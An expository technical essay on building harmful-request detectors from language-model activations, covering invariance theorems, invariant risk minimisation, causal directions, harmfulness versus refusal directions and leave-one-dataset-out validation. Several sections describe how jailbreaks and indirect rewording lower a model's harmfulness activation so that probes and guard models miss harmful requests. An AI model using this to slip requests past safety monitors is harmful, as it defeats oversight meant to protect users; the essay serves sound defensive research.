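Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that predicting from an invariant set is the best defence against an adversary who can change everything else. Let x_S be the features in the set and x_N the remaining ones. The theorem assumes that p(y | x_S) is the same in every training source and also in the test data. Its predictor is

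f_S(x) = average of y given x_S

which is the probability of harm when y is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones. Among all continuous functions of all the features, f_S has the smallest worst-case squared error over the distributions that share p(y | x_S), apart from a technical condition on their densities. A linear version of the theorem compares f_S only with other linear predictors, and assumes in addition that y is a linear function of x_S plus noise with the same distribution everywhere.

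For any predictor f that uses all the features and any distribution Q in the allowed set, the proof constructs a distribution P that keeps Q's joint distribution of x_S and y but draws the other features, x_N, independently of both. P has the same p(y | x_S) as Q, so it is also in the allowed set. Under P, x_N is noise, so f can do no better than f_S. And f_S has the same error under P as under Q, because it ignores x_N. So for every Q there is a P on which f does at least as badly as f_S does on Q, which means the worst-case error of f cannot be lower than that of f_S.

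In the example, the proof only requires the adversary to choose style by a fair coin toss, which cuts the accuracy of the classifier with both features to 50%. The reversal, which cuts it to 10%, is more than the proof requires. The same argument works for log loss and error rate, since pure noise cannot improve on the best prediction from x_S under either measure.

The theorem's guarantee is limited because the set of allowed distributions depends on the choice of S. In the example, half the requests are harmful in every source, so the empty set of features is also invariant. For the empty set, the theorem implies that giving every request a 50% probability of harm is worst-case optimal. This is true if the adversary may also reverse the relation between meaning and harm, but it is useless for building a filter. A developer therefore has to decide which relations attackers can change before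 using the theorem to choose features.

The assumption about the test data is also impossible to check in advance, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge.

They also compare average errors in a model with one unstable feature, whose relation to the target varies randomly from source to source. If that relation averages zero, the invariant predictor has the lower expected error. If it usually points the same way, the invariant predictor has the lower expected error only when the relation varies enough between sources. A style cue that is usually right can therefore be worth keeping for ordinary traffic.

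### Finding an invariant set from data

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for an invariant set of features by fitting a regression on each subset and testing whether its errors have the same distribution in every training source. Of the subsets that pass, they keep the one with the lowest validation error. The method uses all the features if the test is so lenient that every subset passes, and predicts a constant if the test is so strict that none do.

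In simulations with six features, the invariant-set method recovered an invariant set once it had more than four training sources. A harder test was to predict one yeast gene's activity from that of other genes, in experiments that deleted one of those other genes. Ordinary regression on the pooled data still worked well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target, but did poorly in the 269 where it was strongly correlated with the target without being a cause. The invariant-set method gave reasonable predictions in both cases. On School, a benchmark with smaller differences between sources, it did no better than pooling.

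The method can only exclude a feature whose relationship to the label changes between training sources, so adding more sources that share a house style helps little. If style had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both sources, it would have passed the test, and the classifier would have failed just as badly on the new data.

Searching for invariant subsets of features is hard to apply to activations. Searching every subset took 1.57 seconds with 10 features and was not feasible with 30, and an activation has far more entries than that. Faster searches exist, but without a guarantee. There is also no particular reason for meaning and style to occupy separate entries, so the useful invariant feature may be a weighted sum of thousands of them.

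### Causal features and bounded shifts

One route to an invariant set goes through causes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes the target by an equation,

y = f(causes of y, noise)

and considers environments that may change the distribution of the features but not this equation or the distribution of its noise. The probability of y given its causes is then the same in every environment, since nothing in the equation has changed. In the linear case, the coefficients in this equation also minimise the largest squared error over all such environments:

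causal coefficients = the b that minimises max over e of E[(yᵉ − b·xᵉ)²]

where e runs over the environments.

This result assumes that environments can disturb the features without limit. If attackers could lower style's agreement with the label only to 80%, a classifier using both features would still be more accurate than one using meaning alone, at 80% versus 75%. Ignoring style helps only when the possible changes are large enough to make style less predictive than meaning.

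Anchor regression, which Bühlmann also describes, is a compromise for bounded shifts. When the environments are separate data sources, it chooses b to minimise

E[(r − r̄)²] + γ · E[r̄²]

where r = y − b·x is the prediction error and r̄ is the average error within the source that the example comes from. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values penalise predictors whose average error differs from source to source.

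The method's main theorem is that, for any b, this quantity equals the worst-case squared error over shifts whose mean square is at most γ times that of the shifts between the training sources. With γ = 4, for example, the worst case covers shifts up to about twice as large as those already seen. Developers can set γ according to how much change they expect, or leave out one source at a time and choose the γ with the smallest worst-case error on the left-out sources.

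The theorem covers only shifts that add a displacement to the variables along directions in which the training sources already differ. This would include a source in which every request is longer, but not a style cue that reverses its meaning. In the example at the start of this section, both features and the label have the same averages in every source, so r̄ is zero for every choice of b once the variables are centred. The penalty is then also zero, and anchor regression gives the same answer as ordinary least squares for any positive γ.

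### Attackers who respond to the classifier

The results so far assume a fixed set of possible environments. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, instead let the shift depend on the classifier. A "leader" commits to a predictor, and a "follower" then changes some of the features to suit their own goal. In their example, a car insurer predicts claims from the car's colour and its number of safety features. A customer can lower the quote by adding safety features, which also reduces the risk of an accident, or by choosing another colour, which does not affect that risk.

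Such manipulation occurs in credit scoring. Some American companies charge applicants a fee to be listed as users of a stranger's credit card account that is in good standing, which improves their credit record without changing how they repay. The scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that it would ignore such accounts, but gave them less weight instead after warnings that excluding them might violate a lending regulation. According to research that Kühne and colleagues cite, excluding the accounts makes no significant difference to overall accuracy, but reduces accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own. Dropping a manipulable feature can therefore reduce accuracy for one group without significantly changing overall accuracy.

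Kühne and colleagues recommend using a set of features called the stable blanket. It contains the causes of the label, the effects of the label that the follower cannot influence directly or indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. A predictor that uses only the causes of the label leaves out some of this information. They prove that the stable blanket is at least as good as the causes alone against a follower who wants to maximise the leader's error, and against one who wants to push the score up or down, whether or not doing so carries a penalty. An attacker whose only aim is to get harmful requests through doesn't quite fit either description, because that goal depends on the label.

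They also fix a gap in the earlier theorem, which let the leader change the set of possible distributions by choosing different features. In their version, this set depends only on what the follower can do. Over that fixed set, the stable blanket is worst-case optimal among all predictors if the follower's interventions can be strong enough. Roughly, this means that for every response there must be another that leaves the stable blanket's distribution unchanged but makes the manipulable features useless as additional evidence.

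Without such strong interventions, avoiding every feature that an attacker can influence may be a mistake. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which a signal always equals the label unless the attacker switches on a disguise, which flips the signal with a probability below one half. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always outputs 50%, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If the disguise flips the signal 10% of the time, a predictor that uses both the signal and the disguise has an error of at most 0.09 whatever the attacker does. A detector should probably keep a feature that rewriting weakens but does not destroy.

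The attacker's strength mattered in their simulations too. A predictor that used all the variables did well when the follower could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as larger changes became possible. In a physical test with a light source and sensors, the follower could substantially influence only the predictor that used every variable. A method that selected invariant sets from three training environments did better than the stable blanket read from the published causal diagram, apparently because the diagram omitted a hidden influence on the sensors.

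Kühne and colleagues leave open what the leader's best strategy is, both in general and against followers who can make only limited changes. They also defer analyzing predictors fitted to finite data, which a follower can exploit by moving into regions where the fit is poor. These gaps matter for content detection because attackers must keep a request intelligible and developers often have only a few hundred prompts.

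### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method from 2019, tries to learn invariant features instead of selecting them from a list. It looks for a transformation Φ of the input and a weight vector β that solve

minimise the average of R_e(Φ, β) over the training sources,
subject to β minimising R_e(Φ, ·) in every source

where R_e is the average loss in source e. The constraint demands that one set of weights be the best possible in every source. In the example, the best weight on meaning alone is 1.10 in both sources, so meaning satisfies it. The best weight on style alone is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in one source and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the other, which breaks the constraint.

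This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice developers add a penalty to each source's loss. The penalty is the squared length of that loss's gradient with respect to β. The gradient is zero when no small change in β would reduce the loss, so the penalty measures how far the shared weights are from being the best for that source.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that several unstable features can combine into one that looks invariant. They study a model with normally distributed features, some with a fixed relation to the label and others whose relation varies by source. Suppose two style features have a within-class variance of 1. Their averages are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (−3, −1) for benign ones in source 1, and (1, 2) and (−1, −2) in source 2. Each feature is unstable. But the combination

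t = (style₁ + 2 · style₂) / √5

averages 2.24 for harmful requests and −2.24 for benign ones in both sources. The same weight on t is the best in each, so t satisfies the constraint and classifies 98.7% of requests correctly. IRM will prefer using t to relying on a meaning feature that is right 75% of the time. If attackers then reverse the style averages of source 2, t is wrong 98.7% of the time.

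A third source with averages (2, 0) and (−2, 0) would expose t, because t then averages only 0.89 for harmful requests. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in this linear model IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if

number of training sources > number of unstable feature dimensions

apart from degenerate cases, and given unlimited data from each source. If there are too few sources, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint with a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so even a perfect optimiser picks the wrong one. In some cases a predictor built from unstable features alone has a lower error rate than the invariant predictor in the training sources.

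No one knows how many dimensions style occupies in a language model's activations. If it varied along 50 independent directions, the theorem would require at least 51 sources. The 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* would be enough for at most 28 dimensions, and fewer if some of the datasets share a style.

When the transformation can be nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero, yet it is wrong on at least about 97.5% of inputs in a sufficiently different environment where the unstable relations reverse. This proves that a small penalty does not guarantee invariance, but not that training would find such a predictor. A linear probe cannot switch rules this way, so the objection about the number of sources is more relevant to it. The same problems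 affect several proposed successors to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between sources.

### Whether the text causes the label

How the labels arise determines what should stay the same from one source to another. When an annotator reads a request and applies a policy, the text is a cause of the label. The causation runs the other way if the label records the writer's intent, because a person who intends harm writes the request accordingly.

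Suppose harmful content becomes rarer in the earlier example, where the meaning feature is right 75% of the time. If intent produces the text, it is natural to assume that the share of harmful requests falls from 50% to 10%, while people with each intent write as they did before. If an annotator judges the text, it is more natural to assume that the share of requests whose meaning feature indicates harm falls from 50% to 10%, while the annotator judges any given text as before.

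| | Intent produces the text | An annotator judges the text |
|---|---|---|
| Share harmful among requests where the feature indicates harm | 75%, then 25% | 75%, then 75% |
| Recall of the feature | 75%, then 75% | 75%, then 25% |
| False positive rate of the feature | 25%, then 25% | 25%, then 3.6% |

When intent produces the text, the change is a label shift, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' test would reject the feature although only the share of harmful requests has changed. Resampling each source to contain equal numbers of harmful and benign requests fixes this. If the label instead comes from an annotator judging the text, the same resampling raises the share of harmful requests among those the feature flags from 75% to 87.5% in the new data. Balancing every dataset by default can therefore make a stable feature look unstable.

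The direction also matters for testing whether style influences a score. Ideally, rewriting a request in another style without changing anything else would not change its score. This property is called counterfactual invariance. Without pairs of original and rewritten requests, a developer can only compare the scores of different requests in different styles, and has to choose whether to compare them across all requests or within each class.

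If intent produces the text, scores should be compared across styles within each class. In the pooled training data of the first example, 85% of blunt requests and 15% of polite ones are harmful. The meaning feature therefore indicates harm for 67.5% of blunt requests and 32.5% of polite ones, even though style has no influence on it. Requiring equal scores across styles without separating the classes would penalise the meaning feature, which the developer wants to keep.

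When annotators assign the labels, the reverse can hold. Suppose meaning and style are unrelated overall, but stricter annotators happened to label the blunt requests. Blunt requests labeled "harmful" will then be milder on average than polite ones. A score that depends only on meaning should therefore differ between styles within the harmful class. The correct requirement is that the score have the same distribution for each style over all requests together.

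Safety datasets contain both kinds of label. XSTest is closer to the annotator case because its labels record its creators' judgement. In Wang and colleagues' training set, a request's label depends on its source dataset, so the class was chosen before the text. A pool of such datasets may satisfy neither requirement exactly.

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the direction of causation makes no observable difference in their model. The model keeps the share of each class fixed, so it lacks the change that distinguishes the table's columns. Data alone may not reveal the direction, so a developer has to find out how each dataset got its labels.

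Using only causal features cannot work for every detector. If the label is the intent that produced the text, then every feature of the text is an effect of the label rather than a cause, and no features would be left to use. Invariance is a more useful criterion in this case, because an effect of intent can still have a stable relation to it.

### Causal features on sixteen real datasets

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help with real shifts. They used 16 tabular classification tasks on subjects such as health, employment and voting, including 14 from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift. Each task is divided into domains, such as racial groups for the diabetes task.

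They sorted each task's features with help from published research and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set added uncertain cases and features that both affect the outcome and are affected by it. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal, obesity is arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal (an effect of the disease). The tasks had between 7 and 7,491 features in total, and their causal sets had between 4 and 20.

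They trained models on each set of features, using methods from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, with 50 rounds of tuning per method. They chose models by validation accuracy on the training domains and then measured accuracy on a domain kept out of training.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate on both the training domains and the new one. When the domain changed, their accuracy fell no more than that of the causal models, within the margin of error. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new domains. The differences between feature sets varied a lot by task. Accuracy on the new domain was around 83% for all the feature sets in the diabetes task, but ranged from roughly 60% to 80% in the income task.

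Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. These methods typically did about as well as standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. The main findings held when they reclassified single features. They claim only that real tabular data rarely meet the theorems' assumptions, not that the theorems are wrong. In their simulations, causal features had the best accuracy on new domains only after a strong shift.

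Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features were often the unstable ones. They examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. The relation to the outcome changed a great deal between domains for many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, but hardly changed for many of the non-causal features. They suggest that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured causes of the outcome also differed between domains.

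This explains why the causal models did worse, but it doesn't help anyone choose features. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature for each task and still didn't obtain a stable set of features. A developer labelling directions in a language model has much less information to work from.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the target is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a group of features that they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model with all the features wins, and if s becomes −1, the model with x alone wins. The simulation confirms that a reversal hurts a model that relied on the old relation. It is weaker evidence about causation, because r appears in the equation that generates y and so helps determine it. What separates x from r here is that one has a stable coefficient and the other doesn't.

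The tabular results mostly concern natural differences between groups of people who had no reason to deceive a classifier. These results give good reason to keep all useful features when the expected shift is static and mild. A person rewriting a jailbreak can make much larger changes and target whatever the detector relies on. Such changes are closer to the strong interventions in the theorems, but none of the 16 tasks tests them.

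### From the meaning of a request to its activation

If attackers rewrite a request without changing what it asks for, the probability of harm given its meaning stays the same, but the probability of harm given a linear probe's score w·x can still change.

Choosing w at right angles to a style vector protects the score only if changing the style does nothing to the activation except add that vector. Rewriting may also weaken the model's representation of the content. If that cuts the distance between the classes' average scores from four standard deviations to one, the probe ranks requests as badly as in the earlier example where only the harmful scores fell, even though w is still at right angles to the style vector and the requests' meaning is unchanged. The meaning feature in the first example would then no longer be right 75% of the time everywhere, because the probe measures the model's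 representation of the meaning rather than the meaning itself.

A guarantee based on Rosenfeld and colleagues' model would need a fixed function that turns the underlying features into the observed data without losing information about them. A language model with fixed weights applies the same function to every text, but the activation of one token at one layer may not preserve everything about the request. Even if it does, the function is far from linear, so a weighted sum of the activation's values may not recover the meaning. The positive result for IRM with enough sources assumes a linear function.

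The invariance assumption must therefore hold for the probe's score, or for whatever features of the activation the probe uses. A developer can test this on labelled requests in existing styles, but not on a style that attackers have yet to invent. How much a score moves when someone rewrites a request depends on the model, layer and direction, so a developer cannot infer it from the yeast gene data of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the population data of Nastl and Hardt or the light sensor data of Kühne and colleagues.

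## Checking whether the direction has a causal role inside the model

A developer can test whether a direction w affects the language model's behavior by changing activations along it and observing what the model does. If pushing activations along w makes the model refuse harmless requests, its later layers respond to something that w measures. Even if the model relies on w, the direction may not hold up better when the data change.

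"Causal" means something different here than in the previous section. There, a causal feature helps determine the label in the world, as when an annotator marks a request as harmful because it asks for a weapon. Here, a direction has a causal role in the model if changing activations along it changes what the model does. Neither property implies the other. If a model refuses "How can I kill a Python process?" because of the verb, a direction for alarming verbs has a causal role in its refusals, even though the verb does not make the request harmful. Conversely, a model may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

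### The argument for causal directions

Spelled out, the case for preferring directions with a causal role runs as follows.

1. On the training data, the model's behaviour depends on the activation along w.
2. On new data, the behaviour depends on the same direction.
3. On new data, the behaviour still matches the label. For example, the model still refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones.
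4. Therefore the activation along w still separates harmful from benign requests on new data.

Experiments on the training prompts can establish the first premise, but the next two need evidence from new data. If the behaviour is refusal, the third premise fails whenever a jailbreak succeeds. A probe along the direction that controls refusal would probably give successful jailbreaks low scores. A developer could instead pick another behaviour, such as the model's answer when asked whether a request is harmful, but would then have to show that jailbreaks do not change that answer.

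### Adding, removing and exchanging

Three interventions are common. Let v be a direction of length 1, x the activation of one input and x′ the activation of another.

adding: x + αv
removing: x − (v·x)v
exchanging: x + (v·x′ − v·x)v

Let v = (1, 0), x = (1, 4) and x′ = (3, −2). Removing the component of x along v gives (0, 4), and exchanging it for that of x′ gives (3, 4). Adding αv to x with α = 10 gives (11, 4), which may be far from any activation that real text produces. Exchanging is less likely to do this because the new value along v comes from a real input.

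If adding the direction v changes the model's behaviour and adding a random vector of the same length does not, later layers respond to v, though they may make little use of it on ordinary text. If adding v has no effect, the information may still be present. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe could read factual concepts from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet adding the difference in means at that layer had no effect.

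Removing the direction from the model's activations tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour persists, other directions may carry the same information, or later layers may rebuild what was removed. Another test runs the model on one input but replaces the activations' component along the direction with the component from a second input. If the output shifts toward the one the second input produces, the component carries information that the model uses to distinguish the two inputs.

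A direction can pass one causal test and fail another. An independent experiment from 2026 tested refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Removing the difference-in-means direction suppressed sycophancy in a Llama-3 model, but removing the logistic regression direction did not. The reverse was true for refusal in a Gemma-2 model, even though adding either direction had shifted the behaviour. The experiment covered only two behaviours, so it can't show how common such mixed results are.

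The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it, because some of its weights may serve only to cancel noise. In the earlier example with two correlated features, the covariance-corrected direction was (1, −0.9), where the negative weight had only this role. A push of length 1 along that direction raises the first feature by only 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. If the model's behaviour depends on the first feature alone, lowering the second has no effect on it.

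In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how well directions classify examples with how strongly they change behaviour in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied the amount of shrinkage to get directions ranging from a strongly corrected one to the plain difference in means. To compare effects on behaviour, they added each direction at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that changed behaviour most were closer to the difference in means than the best probe directions were. The best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means on truthfulness,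 but about the same effect on sentiment.

Requiring a probe's direction to have a causal role can lower its detection accuracy somewhat. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later computation, steering improved, but median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Similar accuracy, different effects on outputs

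Marks and Tegmark tested probes for both accuracy on new datasets and effect on outputs, using simple true or false statements and models from the LLaMA-2 family. To find which activations influenced the model's answer, they gave it a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The influential activations were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt. They trained their probes on the activations at the end of the statement.

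On datasets with new topics and sentence structures, difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression for the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and less accurate for the one with 7 billion. Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The test statements were all about the meanings of Spanish words, a topic absent from every probe's training data. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it rated false statements true as confidently as it rated true ones, or the reverse.

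| Training statements (13-billion-parameter model) | Logistic regression: false to true, true to false | Difference in means: false to true, true to false |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 |
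| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |

The two rules had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, despite the large differences in their effects. Some of the difference in effect may be an artefact of how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They made each one just long enough to move the probe's score from the average false statement to the average true one. For logistic regression, this gives the projection of the difference in means onto w, which is half as long as the difference in means if the two are 60 degrees apart. The difference in means still did better for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, which does not have this problem. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in effect between the rules was much smaller.

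The probes in the last row of the table were trained to tell text with a likely final word from text with an unlikely one. They detected truth poorly overall, and did worse than chance on some datasets where false statements are the more probable text. Yet in the false-to-true test, their difference in means changed the model's answers almost as much as the one trained on cities did. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a direction for probability could be mistaken for a direction for truth. Intervention results from a single dataset, like accuracy, can therefore be misleading when a probe has learned a shortcut.

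Marks and Tegmark found that adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones in the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the probes' effect on the model's answers. They had no explanation for this.

### Predicting whether the model's answer is right

The best evidence for using causal directions comes from a different problem, predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One of the five tasks is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The shifted versions change the currency symbol or add typos, which leave the right answer unchanged but make the model less accurate.

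For each task, Huang and colleagues started from a simple algorithm that the model might be using and searched for the part of the activation that holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results. They looked for directions along which swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. To judge a new question, they copied its activation along those directions into several questions that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as expected, they predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly too. This method did best on 8 of 10 shifted test sets and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

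They also trained ordinary linear probes, which are closer to a content detector. On the five original tasks, probes on the causally located features had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for probes on the last token of the prompt. The gap was wider on the ten shifted test sets, where the averages were 0.78 and 0.71. Nearly all of the advantage came from three tasks, and the probes were practically tied on the other two.

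It's not clear that this carries over to harmful requests. If a model fails to compute an intermediate result it needs, that is direct evidence that its answer is wrong. Harmfulness is a property of the request, and a model can process a harmful request without any such failure. Even for predicting correctness, Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that had strong causal effects but predicted poorly under shift, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Their best method also has to run the model many times per question, so it lacks the main advantage of a probe, which is low compute use.

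A model can also use a different direction on new data. Opiełka and Rosenbusch (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied vectors chosen for their causal effect on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats, such as open-ended questions and another question type. Vectors chosen for consistency across formats steered the model less well in the original format but better in new ones. These experiments tested steering, not detection, but they show that selecting for causal effect and selecting for stability can produce different vectors.

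### Successful edits at random locations

A developer also has to decide which part of the model to read, and a successful edit at one location does not prove that the concept is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a counterexample using Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads (parallel units of the attention step). Following earlier work, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head to recognise truthful answers and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

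Adding the difference in means at those heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same procedure at 16 random heads did much worse and often had no noticeable effect. That looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with an edit optimised to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones. At the chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, and it often worked just as well at random heads. They also edited 24 heads picked at random, one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as the full fine-tuning, although none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

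The chosen heads' earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from how the edit was built. A head with an inaccurate probe gives a noisy difference in means, so an edit along it is weak even if a better edit at the same head would succeed. The optimised edits are more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because their strength depends on the input, so the result does not make every simple steering test worthless. But a developer can't judge whether a head is a good place to read a concept by how well an edit there works.

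### Harmfulness and refusal

Interventions are useful for testing which of two related concepts a direction tracks. A probe trained to separate requests the model refuses from requests it answers may detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than that the request is harmful. Harm and refusal coincide on most training prompts but not on successful jailbreaks, where the model answers a harmful request.

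Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens between every request and the reply. For harmful requests that the model answered, activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

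Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at each token, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their average cosine similarity was around 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either one could make models refuse harmless requests, so the two directions could not be told apart by refusals alone. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

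Latent Guard is a detector built from the activations at the end of the request. It compares a new activation with the average of 100 harmful examples and the average of 100 harmless ones. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, it was right 42%, 65% and 75% of the time on the three models, while Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained for moderation, was right between 0% and 18% of the time. Llama Guard 3 did better on Qwen2 when jailbreaks wrapped a request in a fixed template, detecting 91% of them compared with 54% for Latent Guard.

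Later work mostly supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) found that the two diverge in certain layers and that the structure is similar in five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that when an attack was spread over a conversation, harmfulness directions separated the classes better than refusal directions in most settings. Developers should therefore probably train on activations from the end of the request and label examples by harm, regardless of whether the model refused them.

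The causal evidence is weaker. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the test with the appended question and found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies from a Qwen2.5 model and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version for Llama, with vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control, adding the harmfulness direction reversed no replies.

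The harmfulness direction also responds to wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent fixed. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. For the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, activation along the harmfulness direction fell between those versions by 3.8 times the standard deviation on ordinary benign prompts. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer to 86% of these softer requests, so the rewriting had not just made them milder.

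A detector based on the harmfulness direction therefore misses many of the requests that matter most, the harmful ones that the model answers. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, Karne's version of Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but 24% of those that it answered. Zhao and colleagues had already seen persuasive rewording lower the harmfulness reading in some cases, and in Karne's data the drop is systematic.

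Karne also intervened on the activations of Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Before the intervention, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne used a separate set of requests to compute the average change in activation from indirect to blunt wording. When Karne added this change to Qwen3Guard's activations without altering the text, the guard flagged all of those indirect requests. Adding a random vector of the same length left the rate between 26% and 28%. Adding a change computed from harmless requests alone still raised the rate to 96%.

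The direction computed from harmless requests controls the guard's verdict almost completely, and it measures how bluntly someone asks. This result covers only one guard and one kind of direction, but it shows that a strong causal role doesn't necessarily make a direction a good detector.

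## Validating on datasets held out of training

A developer still has to measure how well a probe works on new data, because a direction can satisfy a worst-case theorem or play a causal role in the model without being a reliable detector. The usual test is a random split, in which the developer shuffles all the labelled prompts, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, so that each prompt is in the test set once. Both methods train and test on prompts from the same datasets, so their results are a poor guide to how well the probe will work on prompts from a new source.

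### Recognising the dataset

Many safety datasets contain only harmful or only benign prompts. AdvBench, for example, consists of harmful requests and Dolly of everyday instructions, so a probe can label a prompt correctly just by recognising which of the two it came from. Length, formatting or house style may be enough to tell them apart.

A classifier could do well on the benchmark in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* just by recognizing which dataset each prompt comes from. The benchmark has 105,034 prompts in 17 test sets, of which six are wholly malicious and five wholly benign. Given the sizes and shares that Fomin lists, a lookup table that scored each prompt based only on the share of malicious examples in its dataset would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of 0.97. On a dataset missing from the table, it would have to give every prompt the same score, so its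 AUC would be 0.5.

A model's activations contain most of the information needed to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to do this using Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of mostly zero features, each intended to have a recognisable meaning. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

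A developer can check whether a probe is picking up differences between datasets instead of harm by testing how well its scores separate two harmless datasets. A probe that detects only harm should get an AUC near 0.5. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an early-layer probe that got 0.866 on this test but only 0.643 when separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

### The procedure

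Leave-one-dataset-out validation tests the probe only on datasets that contributed nothing to its training.

1. Collect datasets that differ in attack type, format and origin, including several benign ones. Merge any that share a template.
2. Remove prompts that occur, exactly or nearly, in more than one dataset.
3. Set one dataset aside. Train on all the others, and choose the layer, the penalty and the threshold without looking at it.
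4. Score every prompt in that dataset.
5. Repeat for each dataset and report every result separately: recall on malicious prompts, the false positive rate on benign ones, and AUC.

For the first step, *JailbreakDB*, published with *SoK* (2025), contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and over a million benign prompts from 14, each labeled by source. A label can stand for a dataset, a larger collection or an attack method, so a developer should check that two labels don't cover the same material. Fomin's benchmark went from 18 datasets to 17 because two of them, Mosscap and Gandalf, used the same system prompt about guarding a password.

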